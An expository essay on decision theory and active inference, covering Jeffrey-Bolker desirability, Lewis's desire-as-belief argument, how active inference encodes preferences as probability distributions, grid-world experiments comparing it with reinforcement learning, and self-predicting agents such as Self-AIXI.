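Suppose the robot does nothing, so that the hut is warm from a fire with probability 0.125 and from the sun alone with probability 0.175. If warmth from the sun has a desirability of 1 and warmth from a fire 0.8, because the fire burns wood, then the desirability of "the hut is warm" is (0.125 × 0.8 + 0.175 × 1)/0.3, or about 0.92. Learning that one of two things is true can't be better news than learning that the better one is true, or worse news than learning that the worse one is. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honour, took this averaging condition as the core of the theory. If someone prefers A to B, they must rank "A or B" between the two.

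Ethan Bolker, a mathematician, had earlier found how far preferences of this kind determine the two numbers. Given one pair P and V, every other pair that fits the same preferences has the form

P′ = P(cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d).

Three conditions apply. The number ad − bc must be positive, so that V′ rises whenever V rises. The number cV + d must be positive for every proposition with positive probability, so that its new probability is also positive. It must equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1.

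If two exclusive possibilities each have a probability of 0.5 and their desirabilities V are 1 and −1, then with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the multiplier cV + d is 1.5 for the good possibility and 0.5 for the bad one. Multiplying the probabilities by it gives 0.75 and 0.25, and dividing the desirabilities by it gives 0.67 and −2. An agent with these new values has the same preferences as one with the original values, although it considers the bad possibility half as likely and twice as bad.

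The averaging rule still holds for P′ and V′ because P and the product PV both add across mutually exclusive propositions. P′ and P′V′ are linear combinations of P and PV, so they add in the same way. In *probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, draws each proposition as an arrow with P as its horizontal coordinate and PV as its vertical one. The slope of an arrow is the proposition's desirability, and the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of the arrows for A and B when the two are mutually exclusive. Bolker's transformations amount to redrawing the axes.

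Demski's example is a traveller at a fork who doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds is real. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (desirability 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). Suppose the traveller gives each combination of world and path a probability of 0.25. The same a, b, c and d then give these results:

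| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, goes left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Left World, goes right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right World, goes left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right World, goes right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

Going left is more desirable than going right both before the change (0.25 against −0.25) and after it (0.22 against −0.29). The path and the world were independent before the change, but after it, going left is evidence of being in Left World, whose probability is 0.67 if the traveller goes left and 0.29 if they go right. A commenter asked how such a correlation could come about. Demski agreed that it was weird, but held that it follows from Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms. Another commenter pointed out that someone who already knows that the path is independent of the world has a reason to reject the new probabilities. In this example,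 that knowledge forces c to be zero, which makes the probabilities unique.

The probabilities are also unique if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, because any nonzero c would then make some probability negative. Even when c can be nonzero, V′ always rises with V. No choice of a, b, c and d eliminates desirability or makes it a function of probability. Bolker's result allows some freedom in how to divide a preference between probability and desirability, but they remain two separate quantities.

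### Dropping the utility function without dropping desire

Jeffrey's approach appeals to researchers in agent foundations, the study of what rational agents are in general, because it needs no utility function. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski criticises a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent has beliefs about complete physical configurations of the universe, and a computable function assigns each configuration a number. An agent that cares about beauty would then need a function that can find beauty in an arrangement of particles.

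Requiring the function to be computable also excludes some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the universe's history day by day can output 10 when it reaches the day of the press. If the agent never presses the button, the program runs forever without outputting −10.

In Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, the agent evaluates events directly, so it never has to evaluate an infinite history. Suppose pressing the button some day is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. If the agent thinks there is a 0.9 probability that it will press some day, its prospects are worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If a month passes without a press and the probability falls to 0.6, they are worth 2. Since pressing now is worth 10 for certain, such an agent would press at once. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a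 utility function, but easy to believe that they have expectations about how good various events would be.

In a critical review published with the post, the reviewer accepts that agents need to be able to care about high-level things, but objects that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory gives only a hint of how they could. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how desirabilities change with evidence. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions.

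Demski drops the function over complete worlds and keeps a desirability for every event alongside its probability, whereas proponents of active inference try to derive the desirability from the probability.

### Why desirability can't be log probability

The simplest way to turn a model's probabilities into preferences is to set V(A) = ln P(A), so that an outcome's desirability is its negative surprise. This violates the averaging rule. Take two exclusive propositions, each with a probability of 0.25 and therefore a desirability of ln 0.25, or −1.39. Their disjunction has a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of −0.69, so the agent would rather hear that one of the two is true than hear which one. The averaging rule requires the disjunction's desirability to be the probability-weighted average of the two, which is −1.39.

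Choosing a different function of probability wouldn't help. Suppose that V(A) = f(P(A)) for some function f. Since P(A)V(A) is additive over mutually exclusive propositions, g(p) = p f(p) must satisfy g(p + q) = g(p) + g(q). If there are propositions of every probability, the only continuous solutions are g(p) = kp for a constant k. Then f(p) = k, so the agent values every proposition equally.

A defender of the idea can reply that the formula was meant only for basic outcomes, such as the two readings on the robot's thermometer. The desirability of each basic outcome is then the logarithm of its probability, and the desirability of everything else is the average that Jeffrey's rule requires. With probabilities of 0.3 for warm and 0.7 for cold, the desirabilities are −1.20 and −0.36, and "warm or cold" gets 0.3 × (−1.20) + 0.7 × (−0.36) = −0.61, which lies between them. This is consistent,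 but it requires a privileged partition, one correct way of dividing the possibilities into basic outcomes.

The choice of partition can reverse the robot's preferences. Suppose the log also records the weather on cold days as clear, cloudy or snowing, and the three are equally common. Each of these new outcomes has a probability of 0.233 and a desirability of −1.46, so "cold" now has a desirability of −1.46 too. Warm still has −1.20, so a robot that preferred a cold hut before the weather was recorded now prefers a warm one. This happens because the desirability of each part depends on its probability, which splitting lowers, and not on a fixed utility as in the earlier thermometer log.

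When a quantity is continuous, preferences read from its probability density depend on the choice of coordinate. Suppose a walker takes between 10 and 20 minutes per kilometre, with every time in that range equally likely. The probability density (the probability per minute) is constant, so the walker should have no favourite pace. The same walks have speeds between 3 and 6 kilometres per hour, but the density per unit of speed is four times as high at 3 as at 6. Measured by speed, the walker prefers the slowest pace to the fastest by ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

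The partition or the coordinates might come from the agent's sensors, and active inference models usually do define preferences over a fixed list of observations or states. But then a robot with a finer thermometer would have different preferences, even if nobody meant to change its goals. Complete descriptions of the world might also supply them, if any exist. Demski points out that Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms rule these out by assuming that any event, however detailed, can be divided further. Their theory, which makes utility functions unnecessary, therefore has no basic outcomes, and the log probabilities of ever finer events fall without limit. Lastly, one could count two possibilities as a single outcome when the agent doesn't care about the difference between them. Many decision theorists do this, but here it would be circular, since the probabilities were supposed to determine what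 the agent cares about.

Using a separate distribution as the target removes much of the difficulty. The ratio of two densities is the same whether one measures pace or speed, so the KL divergence from the forecast to the target doesn't depend on the coordinates. It also stays the same when outcomes are divided more finely, as long as the forecast and target divide each outcome in the same proportions. Expected log probability under the target alone does depend on the coordinates in continuous spaces, so a designer who uses it has to choose them along with the target.

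Even with a separate target and a fixed list of observations, active inference doesn't quite follow Jeffrey's rule. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, writes the target as an exponentiated reward and examines the usual score for a policy, which has two parts. The first is the expected log probability of the observations, which is an average over the agent's beliefs, as Jeffrey's rule requires. The second, a bonus for the information the observations are expected to give about hidden states, isn't such an average.

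After the robot lights the stove, the fire is burning with probability 0.75, and the next thermometer reading is expected to provide 0.38 nats of information about whether it is. If the robot already knew whether the fire was burning, the reading would provide no information, so this part of the score is higher when the robot is uncertain than when it knows either answer. Wei shows that this information bonus can substitute for the practical value of information, which a planner that looked far enough ahead would calculate from rewards alone, but warns that the bonus can distract the agent if the rewards are too small.

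### Lewis on desire as belief

Philosophers have a related debate, which goes back to David Hume. Hume held that no belief rationally requires a particular desire. An anti-Humean might reply that a rational person desires something exactly as much as they believe it to be good. David Lewis put this reply into Jeffrey's framework in 1988 and argued that it leads to a contradiction. For each proposition A, let A° be the proposition that A is good. The thesis, which Lewis called Desire as Belief, is that

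V(A) = P(A°)

for every A, whatever the person's probabilities happen to be. Lewis's first proof was algebraic, and he later called it needlessly complicated. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, set out the simpler argument that he published in 1996:

1. The thesis holds both before and after the person learns something.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. Lewis's reason is that V(A) is already an average over the ways in which A could be true.
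3. After the person learns A, the probability of A° is P(A° given A). By the first two steps, this must equal P(A°), so A and A° must be independent.
4. Ordinary learning can destroy that independence.

For the last step, let A be "the hut is warm", and suppose that A and A° are independent, each with probability 0.5. The four combinations of true and false then each have probability 0.25. Now the person learns that A and A° aren't both true. The three remaining combinations each have probability 1/3, so P(A°) is 1/3. But if the hut is warm, A° must be false, so P(A° given A) is 0. The person should therefore desire warmth to degree 1/3, but to degree 0 after learning that the hut is warm. This contradicts the second step, by which learning that the hut is warm shouldn't change the desire. According to *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004), the thesis still fails if the two sides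 need only be roughly equal, or proportional, because they can differ dramatically.

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but question its assumption that A° is the same proposition whatever the person believes and wants. If "good" partly depends on the speaker's state of mind, A° can change as the probabilities change, and the proof no longer applies. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because for almost any V(A) one can find some proposition with that probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories of what "good" or "right" means already imply this dependence, so it doesn't have to be invented for the purpose.

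Bradley and List dispute the second step instead. They describe each possible world by its ordinary facts and its facts about value, and assume that a person's probabilities for the two are independent. If A concerns only ordinary facts and A° only value, learning more ordinary facts never makes A and A° dependent, so the contradiction doesn't arise. In the example, the independence was broken by the news that the hut isn't both warm and better warm, which mixes the two kinds of fact. They argue that someone who learns that sort of thing has every reason to change what they want. Lewis's argument therefore works only when its second step is implausible.

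A drawback of the reply is that, under this assumption, a person could watch everyone in warm huts fall ill without becoming any less confident that warmth is good. Bradley and List don't claim that people can always separate the two kinds of fact. They also think the thesis is least objectionable when it covers only complete descriptions of the ordinary facts, and these descriptions form another privileged partition.

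Even if Lewis's proof fails, other work counts against the thesis. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that the proof's second step contradicts the standard version of Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis was using. In that version, a proposition that is certain has a desirability of zero, so learning A normally does change V(A). But the paper also refutes, without using that step, every form of the thesis that has only two levels of goodness. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek thought that causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about and not by what it would be evidence for, offered a way to avoid Lewis's conclusion. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replies that versions of Lewis's argument arise there too, except in one formulation that he finds objectionable for other reasons.

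Lewis's result affects an agent that has beliefs about whether outcomes are good, revises those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and uses their probabilities as its desires. It doesn't affect an agent with a separate preference distribution, such as the robot. The robot's 0.9 for warm isn't a belief that anything is good, and the robot doesn't revise it when evidence comes in.

The argument is shortest for an agent that wants whatever it predicts. For that agent, A° is A, and the third step requires P(A given A), which is 1, to equal P(A). The agent must therefore already be certain of everything it gives a nonzero probability. Using ln P(A) as the desirability gives the same result. A defender could follow Bradley and List and give up the second step, since nothing is more strongly correlated with A than A itself. The robot would then want a cold hut more as soon as it learned that the hut was cold.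 But this doesn't answer the disjunction argument, which doesn't use the second step.

A nearby version is consistent with decision theory. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that both sides should accept that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. Control as inference has this form if the desirability of A is the probability of success given A, rather than the probability of A or of some separate proposition about A. Desirability then obeys Jeffrey's averaging rule. But the probabilities of success serve as a utility function, and the robot couldn't learn them by watching the thermometer.

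## How active inference builds preferences into a model

Active inference has one formula for perception and another for choosing a policy. Only the second contains preferences, although the two look alike and papers often present them as a single principle.

### From perception to planning

Suppose the hut robot has done nothing all night and the thermometer reads warm in the morning. The robot has to work out whether a fire is burning or the sun alone has warmed the hut. Before the reading, the probability of a fire was 0.125, and Bayes' rule raises it to 0.125/0.3, or about 0.42. In larger models this calculation takes too long, because it has to add up every combination of hidden states. The agent instead makes a guess Q(s), which gives each hidden state s a probability, and adjusts it to minimise the variational free energy:

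F = KL(Q(s), P(s)) − Σ Q(s) ln P(o|s).

P(s) is the belief before the reading, and P(o|s) is the probability of observation o in state s. The divergence, known as complexity, grows as the guess moves away from the earlier belief. The sum, known as accuracy, is higher when the guess explains the reading better. If the robot keeps its old belief, the complexity is 0 and the accuracy is −1.408, so F is 1.408 nats. If it moves to 0.42, the complexity rises to 0.265 but the accuracy improves to −0.939, and F falls to 1.204. No guess gives a lower F, because F equals the surprise of the reading (−ln 0.3, or 1.204) plus the divergence from the guess to the correct answer, which can't be negative.

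Preferences play no part in this. A robot that wanted a cold hut would draw the same conclusion about the fire.

Policies are harder to score, because the readings they will lead to haven't arrived yet. The agent has to average over the readings that its model predicts. The result is the expected free energy G, one number per policy, and lower is better. One standard way of writing it is

G = KL(Q(o|π), P(o|C)) + Σ Q(s|π) H[P(o|s)].

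Q(o|π) and Q(s|π) are the forecasts of observations and hidden states under policy π. P(o|C) is the preference distribution, where C stands for the numbers that specify it, and H is entropy. The divergence is the risk, which a matching agent minimises. The sum is the ambiguity, which measures how unpredictable the observations would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state.

The other standard way of writing it is

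G = −(information gain) − Σ Q(o|π) ln P(o|C).

Expected free energy can be written as risk plus ambiguity, or as the negative of the sum of information gain and pragmatic value. Information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden states from the observations. Pragmatic value is the expected log probability of the observations under the preference distribution. The two versions are equal because risk is the negative entropy of the forecast minus the pragmatic value, and information gain is the entropy of the forecast minus the ambiguity.

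For the robot, whose preference distribution gives warm 0.9, the figures in nats (rounded) are:

| | Does nothing | Lights the stove |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| Ambiguity | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Information gain | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Pragmatic value | −1.64 | −0.54 |
| Expected free energy | 1.47 | 0.17 |

The preference distribution appears once in each version, in the risk in one and in the pragmatic value in the other, and everything else comes from the forecast. Programs commonly give each policy a probability proportional to exp(−G), so this robot would light the stove with probability 0.79.

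Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, argue by contradiction that an agent should choose policies with a low expected free energy. If a creature that minimises free energy did not expect to choose such policies, it would infer that it was going to follow other policies, and would follow them, so it would not be a creature that minimises free energy. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, use the same argument but concede that it doesn't settle how to construct the expected free energy. The argument also doesn't constrain C, so a creature can satisfy it whether it wants a warm hut or a cold one.

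### Preferences and the model's own marginal

A generative model already contains a probability for each observation. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways the hut could be warm gives the marginal probability of warm, P(o|m), where m is the model. Champion and colleagues stress that P(o|C) is a different distribution from P(o|m). Since P(o|m) is the generative model's only marginal distribution over observations, P(o|C) isn't part of the model.

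Champion and colleagues give an example of earlier papers that equated an agent's preferences with P(o|m), also called the evidence for a model. They quote a passage in which Parr and Friston compare an agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm prior beliefs. The passage states that the agent's preference "is the same as the evidence" for a model.

Suppose the robot in the hut has always done nothing, so its model gives warm a marginal probability of 0.3. If it uses 0.3 as its target, doing nothing has no risk, and the expected free energy of doing nothing is just the ambiguity, 0.44. Lighting the stove has a risk of 0.53 and a total expected free energy of 0.66. The robot therefore leaves the stove unlit, although the same formula led it to light the stove when the target was 0.9.

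Equating the distributions also places an unintended constraint on the theory. Parr and Friston's derivation multiplies P(o|C) by the ordinary probability of a hidden state given an observation, P(s|o). Champion and colleagues prove that this step is valid only if the agent already expects the states it prefers. By Bayes' rule, P(s|o) is proportional to P(o|s)P(s). Wanting a fire doesn't change how well a fire heats the hut, so P(o|s) should be the same in the goal as in the model. If P(s|o) is also the same in both, then P(s) must be too.

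The hut shows how demanding this is. For the hut to be warm with probability 0.9, a fire must be burning with probability 0.875, because 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.9. If fires were that common, a warm reading would make a fire 97% probable. For the robot that does nothing, the figure is 42%. Treating these two figures as the same would require the probability of a fire to be both 0.875 and 0.125. According to Champion and colleagues, the problem seems to be confined to older papers, and a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston avoids it.

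Champion and colleagues avoid it by keeping the forecast and the target separate. The forecast combines the agent's current estimate of the hidden state, its model of how actions change that state, and P(o|s). The target combines a desired probability for each hidden state with the same P(o|s), so a designer can specify only some preferences over observations.

This counts against the reading that the model that makes the predictions also encodes the goal. The target uses the model's P(o|s), but the desired states come from elsewhere, and a designer could replace them without changing any prediction. The objection is stronger against the reading that the agent's actual predictions are its goal, because that reading needs the equation that Champion and colleagues reject. This leaves the weakest reading, that a probability distribution can express a goal.

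Champion and colleagues mention one possible exception. In some recent work by Friston and others, the target is a steady state, a pattern of states to which a physical system keeps returning. P(o|m) might then describe the same pattern, so the two distributions could coincide. But Champion and colleagues point out that an active inference system isn't always at its steady state. A healthy person indoors is close to theirs, while the walker in the snowstorm is not and needs a goal that differs from what the model predicts.

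### One deliberately biased model

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues, 2020) describes an active inference agent as having a single generative model, deliberately biased to give higher probability to the observations that the agent should seek. Control as inference instead keeps the model of the world accurate and adds a success variable to it.

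Millidge and colleagues regard this as a real difference between active inference and control as inference, with drawbacks and benefits. The biased model has one less degree of freedom, because the probabilities of observations now encode the goal. In return, the active inference formula includes an information gain term, so the agent explores to learn about hidden states. The standard form of control as inference encourages exploration only by rewarding random variation in the agent's actions. Millidge and colleagues connect the biased model with "enactive" theories of mind, which treat perception and action as one continuous loop rather than as separate steps of building an accurate picture of the world and then deciding what to do.

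Another variant puts the bias into P(o|s), the link between hidden states and observations. With a suitable choice of bias, this variant has the same formula as control as inference in a world without hidden states. The observations now measure value, so they can't also serve as evidence about hidden states. In the hut, if the model gave "warm" a probability of 0.9 whether or not a fire was burning, the robot could learn nothing about the fire from the thermometer.

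Even the main version needs more than biased probabilities. In the formula that Millidge and colleagues give for expected free energy, the biased distribution appears only inside the logarithm. The average is over a second distribution, Q, which has to describe what would actually happen under each policy. If Q were also biased and gave warm a probability of 0.9 under every policy, doing nothing would have the same pragmatic value as lighting the stove, and the robot would have no reason to light it. To tell good policies from bad ones, an agent needs a forecast that can differ from what it prefers. So Millidge and colleagues disagree with Champion and colleagues less about the calculation than about which parts of it to call the "generative model".

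Parr and Friston's 2019 paper describes two ways to handle preferences. In the first, the agent uses expected free energy, and preferences stay outside the generative model and affect only the prior probabilities of policies. The paper then proposes a "generalised" free energy, which treats future observations as hidden states and makes preferences an explicit factor of the model. The agent updates its beliefs about policies with equations of the same form in both versions, but the quantities in them differ.

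The generalised version brings back optimistic inference, but its formula penalises each policy according to how much preferences distort the forecast. This favours policies that would lead to the preferred outcomes anyway. Parr and Friston defend the optimism by arguing that nobody would shop for ingredients without believing that they would eat dinner. But a shopper only needs to believe that dinner is more likely with ingredients than without them, and people buy lottery tickets even though they expect to lose.

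### The merging problem

Gottwald and Braun object that nothing in probability theory determines how to combine a predictive model with a preference distribution. Bayes' rule tells an agent how to condition on what it has observed. It doesn't tell the agent how to condition on what it would like to observe. They find two main proposals in the literature:

- **Scoring policies.** The agent calculates a value for each policy, usually −G, and makes the prior probability of the policy proportional to the exponential of that value.
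- **Multiplying directly.** The agent multiplies the model's probability for each future observation by its preference probability, and then infers which action fits the product best.

Multiplying directly gives the same result as control as inference. In the hut, it gives a 0.69 probability of lighting the stove, while scoring policies gives 0.79. The choice of value function can also change which option is preferred. On risk alone, the stove is preferred to the furnace that never fails, because its risk is lower (0.04 nats against 0.11). When ambiguity is added to risk, the furnace has the lower total (0.11 against 0.17) because it has no ambiguity. The forecasts and the target are the same in all these calculations.

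The more popular method, scoring policies, also undermines the claim that perception and action minimise one quantity. In ordinary variational inference, the model stays fixed while the agent adjusts its guess to fit it. When policies are scored, the score G depends on the guess, so adjusting the guess also changes the model. Most papers ignore this dependence and have the agent infer hidden states by minimising one free energy, then infer policies by minimising another. Gottwald and Braun call this separation a design choice that doesn't follow from the formalism. Champion and colleagues conclude that variational and expected free energy are very different quantities, although older papers treated them as counterparts.

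In Gottwald and Braun's simulations of agents moving around a grid, accounting for the dependence between successive hidden states could greatly change the agents' behaviour. A common shortcut treats these states as independent, which sometimes stopped agents from pursuing their goals even in very simple tasks.

A designer can still use active inference by choosing one way of combining the distributions and checking that it works. But the theory does not specify how an animal combines its model with its preferences, so anyone who uses them to explain the animal's behaviour must also say how it does this.

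The engineering case for active inference relies on the single objective that Gottwald and Braun question. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) considers robots that must meet deadlines on a limited and changing supply of power. Engineers usually build perception, learning, planning and control as separate subsystems. De Vries proposes that all four minimise the same objective, variational free energy, through small calculations that pass messages between neighbouring parts of a model. A robot can interrupt these calculations when time or power runs short, so its performance should decline gradually instead of failing outright.

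A preference distribution fits this design well because it can be another factor in the model, included in the same message passing. A conventional reward function would need a separate planner, although control as inference shows that the exponential of a reward can also be a factor in a probabilistic model. The advantage therefore comes more from the method of calculation than from preferences themselves. Someone must still choose the factor. De Vries makes a theoretical and architectural case and gives no benchmark comparisons with existing methods.

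### Active inference on a frozen lake

Sajid and colleagues compare active inference with reinforcement learning on a small scale. They used a three-by-three grid version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a frozen lake to fetch a frisbee without falling into a hole. The frisbee was on one of two squares and the hole was on the other. The agent scored 100 for reaching the frisbee, and an episode ended when it reached either square or had made 15 moves.

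The active inference agent observed its position and a score that could be positive, neutral or negative. Sajid and colleagues fixed its log preferences at 4 nats for a positive score and −4 for a negative one, which makes a positive score about 3,000 (e⁸) times as probable as a negative one. If a neutral score has a log preference of 0, the preference distribution gives a positive score a probability of 0.98. This can't be a forecast for every step, since even the shortest route to the frisbee takes three moves.

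Two of the other agents used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action in each position. One of these acted at random 10% of the time, and the other began at random and gradually stopped. A third agent used Bayesian reinforcement learning, which learns a model of the environment and keeps track of how uncertain it is. The last was an active inference agent with flat preferences, so that no outcome was better than any other. Each agent played 500 episodes in each of 200 trials. In one condition the frisbee stayed where it was, and in the other it swapped places with the hole five times. The average scores were:

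| Agent | Frisbee stays | Frisbee moves |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, decreasing randomness | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference, flat preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The active inference agent has a large lead when the frisbee moves, but its preference distribution doesn't explain it. The designers built two contexts into the agent's generative model, one for each arrangement of frisbee and hole. After the first swap, the agent inferred that the context had changed and recovered within one episode. The reinforcement learning agents had no such contexts and performed worse for about 40 episodes. The Bayesian reinforcement learning agent took longer to recover after each later swap, because new evidence had to outweigh all the evidence it had gathered for the old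 location. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent with explicit contexts might do as well as their active inference agent.

The agent with flat preferences is a useful control because it had the same knowledge of the lake as the successful agent. It reached the frisbee only half the time. It learned as much from finding the hole as from finding the frisbee, since either discovery reveals where the other one is. Its predictive model gave it a reason to explore but no reason to prefer the frisbee. Sajid and colleagues also tested agents that learned their preferences from experience, and some of these came to prefer the hole.

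A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of writing a goal as probabilities. Sajid and colleagues gave the reinforcement learning agents several reward functions and copied each one into the active inference agent's preferences. Here the frisbee stayed in one place, and 100 agents of each kind played 100 episodes. In the four versions that rewarded reaching the frisbee, the Bayesian reinforcement learning agents scored between 99.7 and 99.9, and the active inference agents between 99.5 and 99.6. Both usually took the shortest route.

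The two methods also failed in the same way. When the only instruction was to avoid the hole, both scored 0 and wandered until time ran out. The hole could be on either of two squares, so the agents avoided both and never learned which one held the frisbee. With no rewards or preferences, Bayesian reinforcement learning scored 40 and active inference 44. These results support the weakest reading of the proposal, because the preference distribution copied the reward function and served the same purpose. Sajid and colleagues attribute the near-equivalence to treating preferences as a reward function. They caution that one small environment can't represent all others, and that a maze with a distracting source of noise might reveal a difference between the methods.

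### Soft goals, hard goals and goal shaping

If a preference distribution serves as a reward function, its details should matter as much as a reward function's do. Torresan and colleagues varied two of these details in an experiment where agents crossed a three-by-three grid from corner to corner. The first was whether the goal was hard or soft. A hard goal puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft goal spreads it over several, with more on those nearer the target. The second was goal shaping, which gives the agent a different preference distribution for each time step, so that the distributions trace a route. Without shaping, the agent uses a single distribution for the final goal at every step.

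The agents didn't know where each action would take them, and they had no record of their past actions. They played 200 episodes of five steps each. Only six of the 256 possible four-move sequences led to the goal.

Agents with hard goals and shaping always succeeded from the eighth episode on. Those with soft goals and shaping learned more slowly and still failed occasionally after episode 17. Without shaping, agents with soft goals did slightly better than those with hard goals, and were at the goal 15% of the time compared with 14.2%. These figures seem to count time steps. If so, a perfect result would be 20%, because an agent can reach the goal only at the last of the five steps. With ten agents in each group, the difference is too small to show that soft goals are generally better.

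Agents without shaping kept making mistakes after they had found the goal because they sometimes gave failing policies a lower risk than successful ones. Risk is the divergence of a policy's forecast outcomes from a target, and a spread-out forecast is often closer to a sharply peaked target than a forecast with its peak in the wrong place. An agent that has rarely tried a policy is unsure where it leads, so its forecast is spread out and the policy looks less risky than it is.

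An agent's risk can be lower for a policy it knows nothing about than for a route it knows will succeed. Suppose a hard goal gives the target square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. The agent knows a route that reaches the target on the fourth move. It is certain to be on the wrong square after each of the first three moves, which adds −ln 0.01, or 4.61 nats, each time. The last move adds only 0.08, for a total risk of 13.9 nats. If the agent knows nothing about a policy, it gives every square a probability of 1/9 at each step. This adds 1.91 nats per step, or 7.6 over four steps.

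Writing expected free energy in terms of pragmatic value and information gain shows where the error comes from. The pragmatic value is −13.9 for the known route and −16.4 for the unknown policy, so an agent that maximised expected log probability would take the known route. The agent chooses the unknown policy only because that policy's forecast has high entropy, 2.2 nats at each step. Since the agent can see which square it is on, all of this entropy counts as information gain. Torresan and colleagues describe the effect as an implicit drive to explore. It can be useful early on, when the agent has much to learn, but it also draws the agent away from a goal it already knows how to reach.

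Goal shaping removes the problem by making the target at each step the next square on the route. If the agent knows the route, each step adds only 0.08 nats, and no unfamiliar policy can do better. Torresan and colleagues suggest soft goals as a partial remedy when nobody can specify a route.

The agents' success depended on how they chose actions as well as on their preferences. For each possible move, an agent added up the probabilities of all the policies in which that move came next, then made the move with the largest total rather than following the single most probable policy. The six successful policies all consist of two moves down and two to the right, so their probabilities added to the totals for those moves even when a failing policy was the most probable single one.

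Shaping also has a drawback, because the agents that followed a marked route settled on it and learned little about the rest of the grid. Agents without a marked route made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a path, though they didn't test this.

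## Agents whose goal is defined by their own predictions

The agents that fetched the frisbee and crossed the grid succeeded because a designer had written down which outcomes they should prefer. On the strongest reading of the proposal, nobody has to do this, because the agent learns a model of what tends to happen and pursues the outcomes to which the model assigns high probability.

### Predictions that make themselves true

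Suppose a walker at a fork is certain of going left. Going left has a surprise of −ln 1, or 0, and going right has infinite surprise, so a walker who minimises surprise goes left and the prediction comes true. A walker who is certain of going right goes right for the same reason. If the left path ends at a cliff, the first walker may foresee the fall and still have no reason to turn back, because the fall is part of the prediction.

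The problem also arises when an agent is uncertain about its own actions. Let p(a) be the probability that the agent assigns to taking action a, and p(x|a) its forecast of outcome x after that action. Its overall prediction for x is Σ p(a)p(x|a), summed over actions. If its forecasts are accurate and it chooses actions with the frequencies p(a), outcomes occur as often as it predicts, and the KL divergence between the actual and predicted distributions is zero. This is true whatever p(a) is, so an agent whose goal is to match its own predictions has no reason to change a habit that it predicts correctly.

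An agent that maximises expected log probability does favour some habits over others. Suppose the hut robot can use its stove, the furnace that always makes the hut warm, or a door that always makes the hut cold when it stands open. One robot has always lit the stove and another has always done nothing, and each has learned how often its hut is warm. The average surprise of the next thermometer reading, in nats, is:

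| | Has always lit the stove | Has always done nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of warm | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Surprise if it does nothing | 1.19 | 0.61 |
| Surprise if it lights the stove | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Surprise if it uses the furnace | 0.22 | 1.20 |
| Surprise if it opens the door | 1.61 | 0.36 |

The first robot switches to the furnace and the second opens the door. As their models adapt to the new habits, the surprise falls towards zero in both huts, and neither robot has a reason to change again. The robots had the same design and options, but their early habits left one permanently warm and the other permanently cold. If they had also counted the surprise of their own actions, they wouldn't have switched, because each was certain it would do what it had always done. A similar loop can arise in a language model whose training rewards confidence in its own answers.

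### Self-prediction with a reward

An agent can predict its own actions without treating the predictions as goals. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience and gives more weight to simpler ones. It then searches all possible futures for the action with the highest expected reward, which no computer could do. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines a variant, Self-AIXI, that predicts its own behaviour instead of searching.

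Self-AIXI has one weighted mixture of possible environments and another of policies it might be following. Each time it acts, it uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the policies that predicted the action. For each possible action, it calculates the total reward it would expect if it took that action and then behaved as it predicts, and it picks the action with the highest total. If it is 99% sure that it will go left but going right has a higher expected reward, it goes right and then gives more weight to the policies that predicted going right.

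Self-AIXI's self-predictions can still affect its choices. Suppose the left path gives a reward of 1, and the right path leads to a second fork where one branch gives 3 and the other gives nothing. If Self-AIXI predicts that it will choose the better branch with a probability of only 0.2, the right path has an expected reward of 0.6, so it goes left. It would choose the 3 at the second fork, but because it never goes there, it never corrects its prediction. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under an assumption that excludes cases like this one. The assumption limits how much worse the agent's predicted behaviour can be after an untried action than after the actions it normally takes. They conjecture that it holds except in exotic cases. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments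 and matched it in two.

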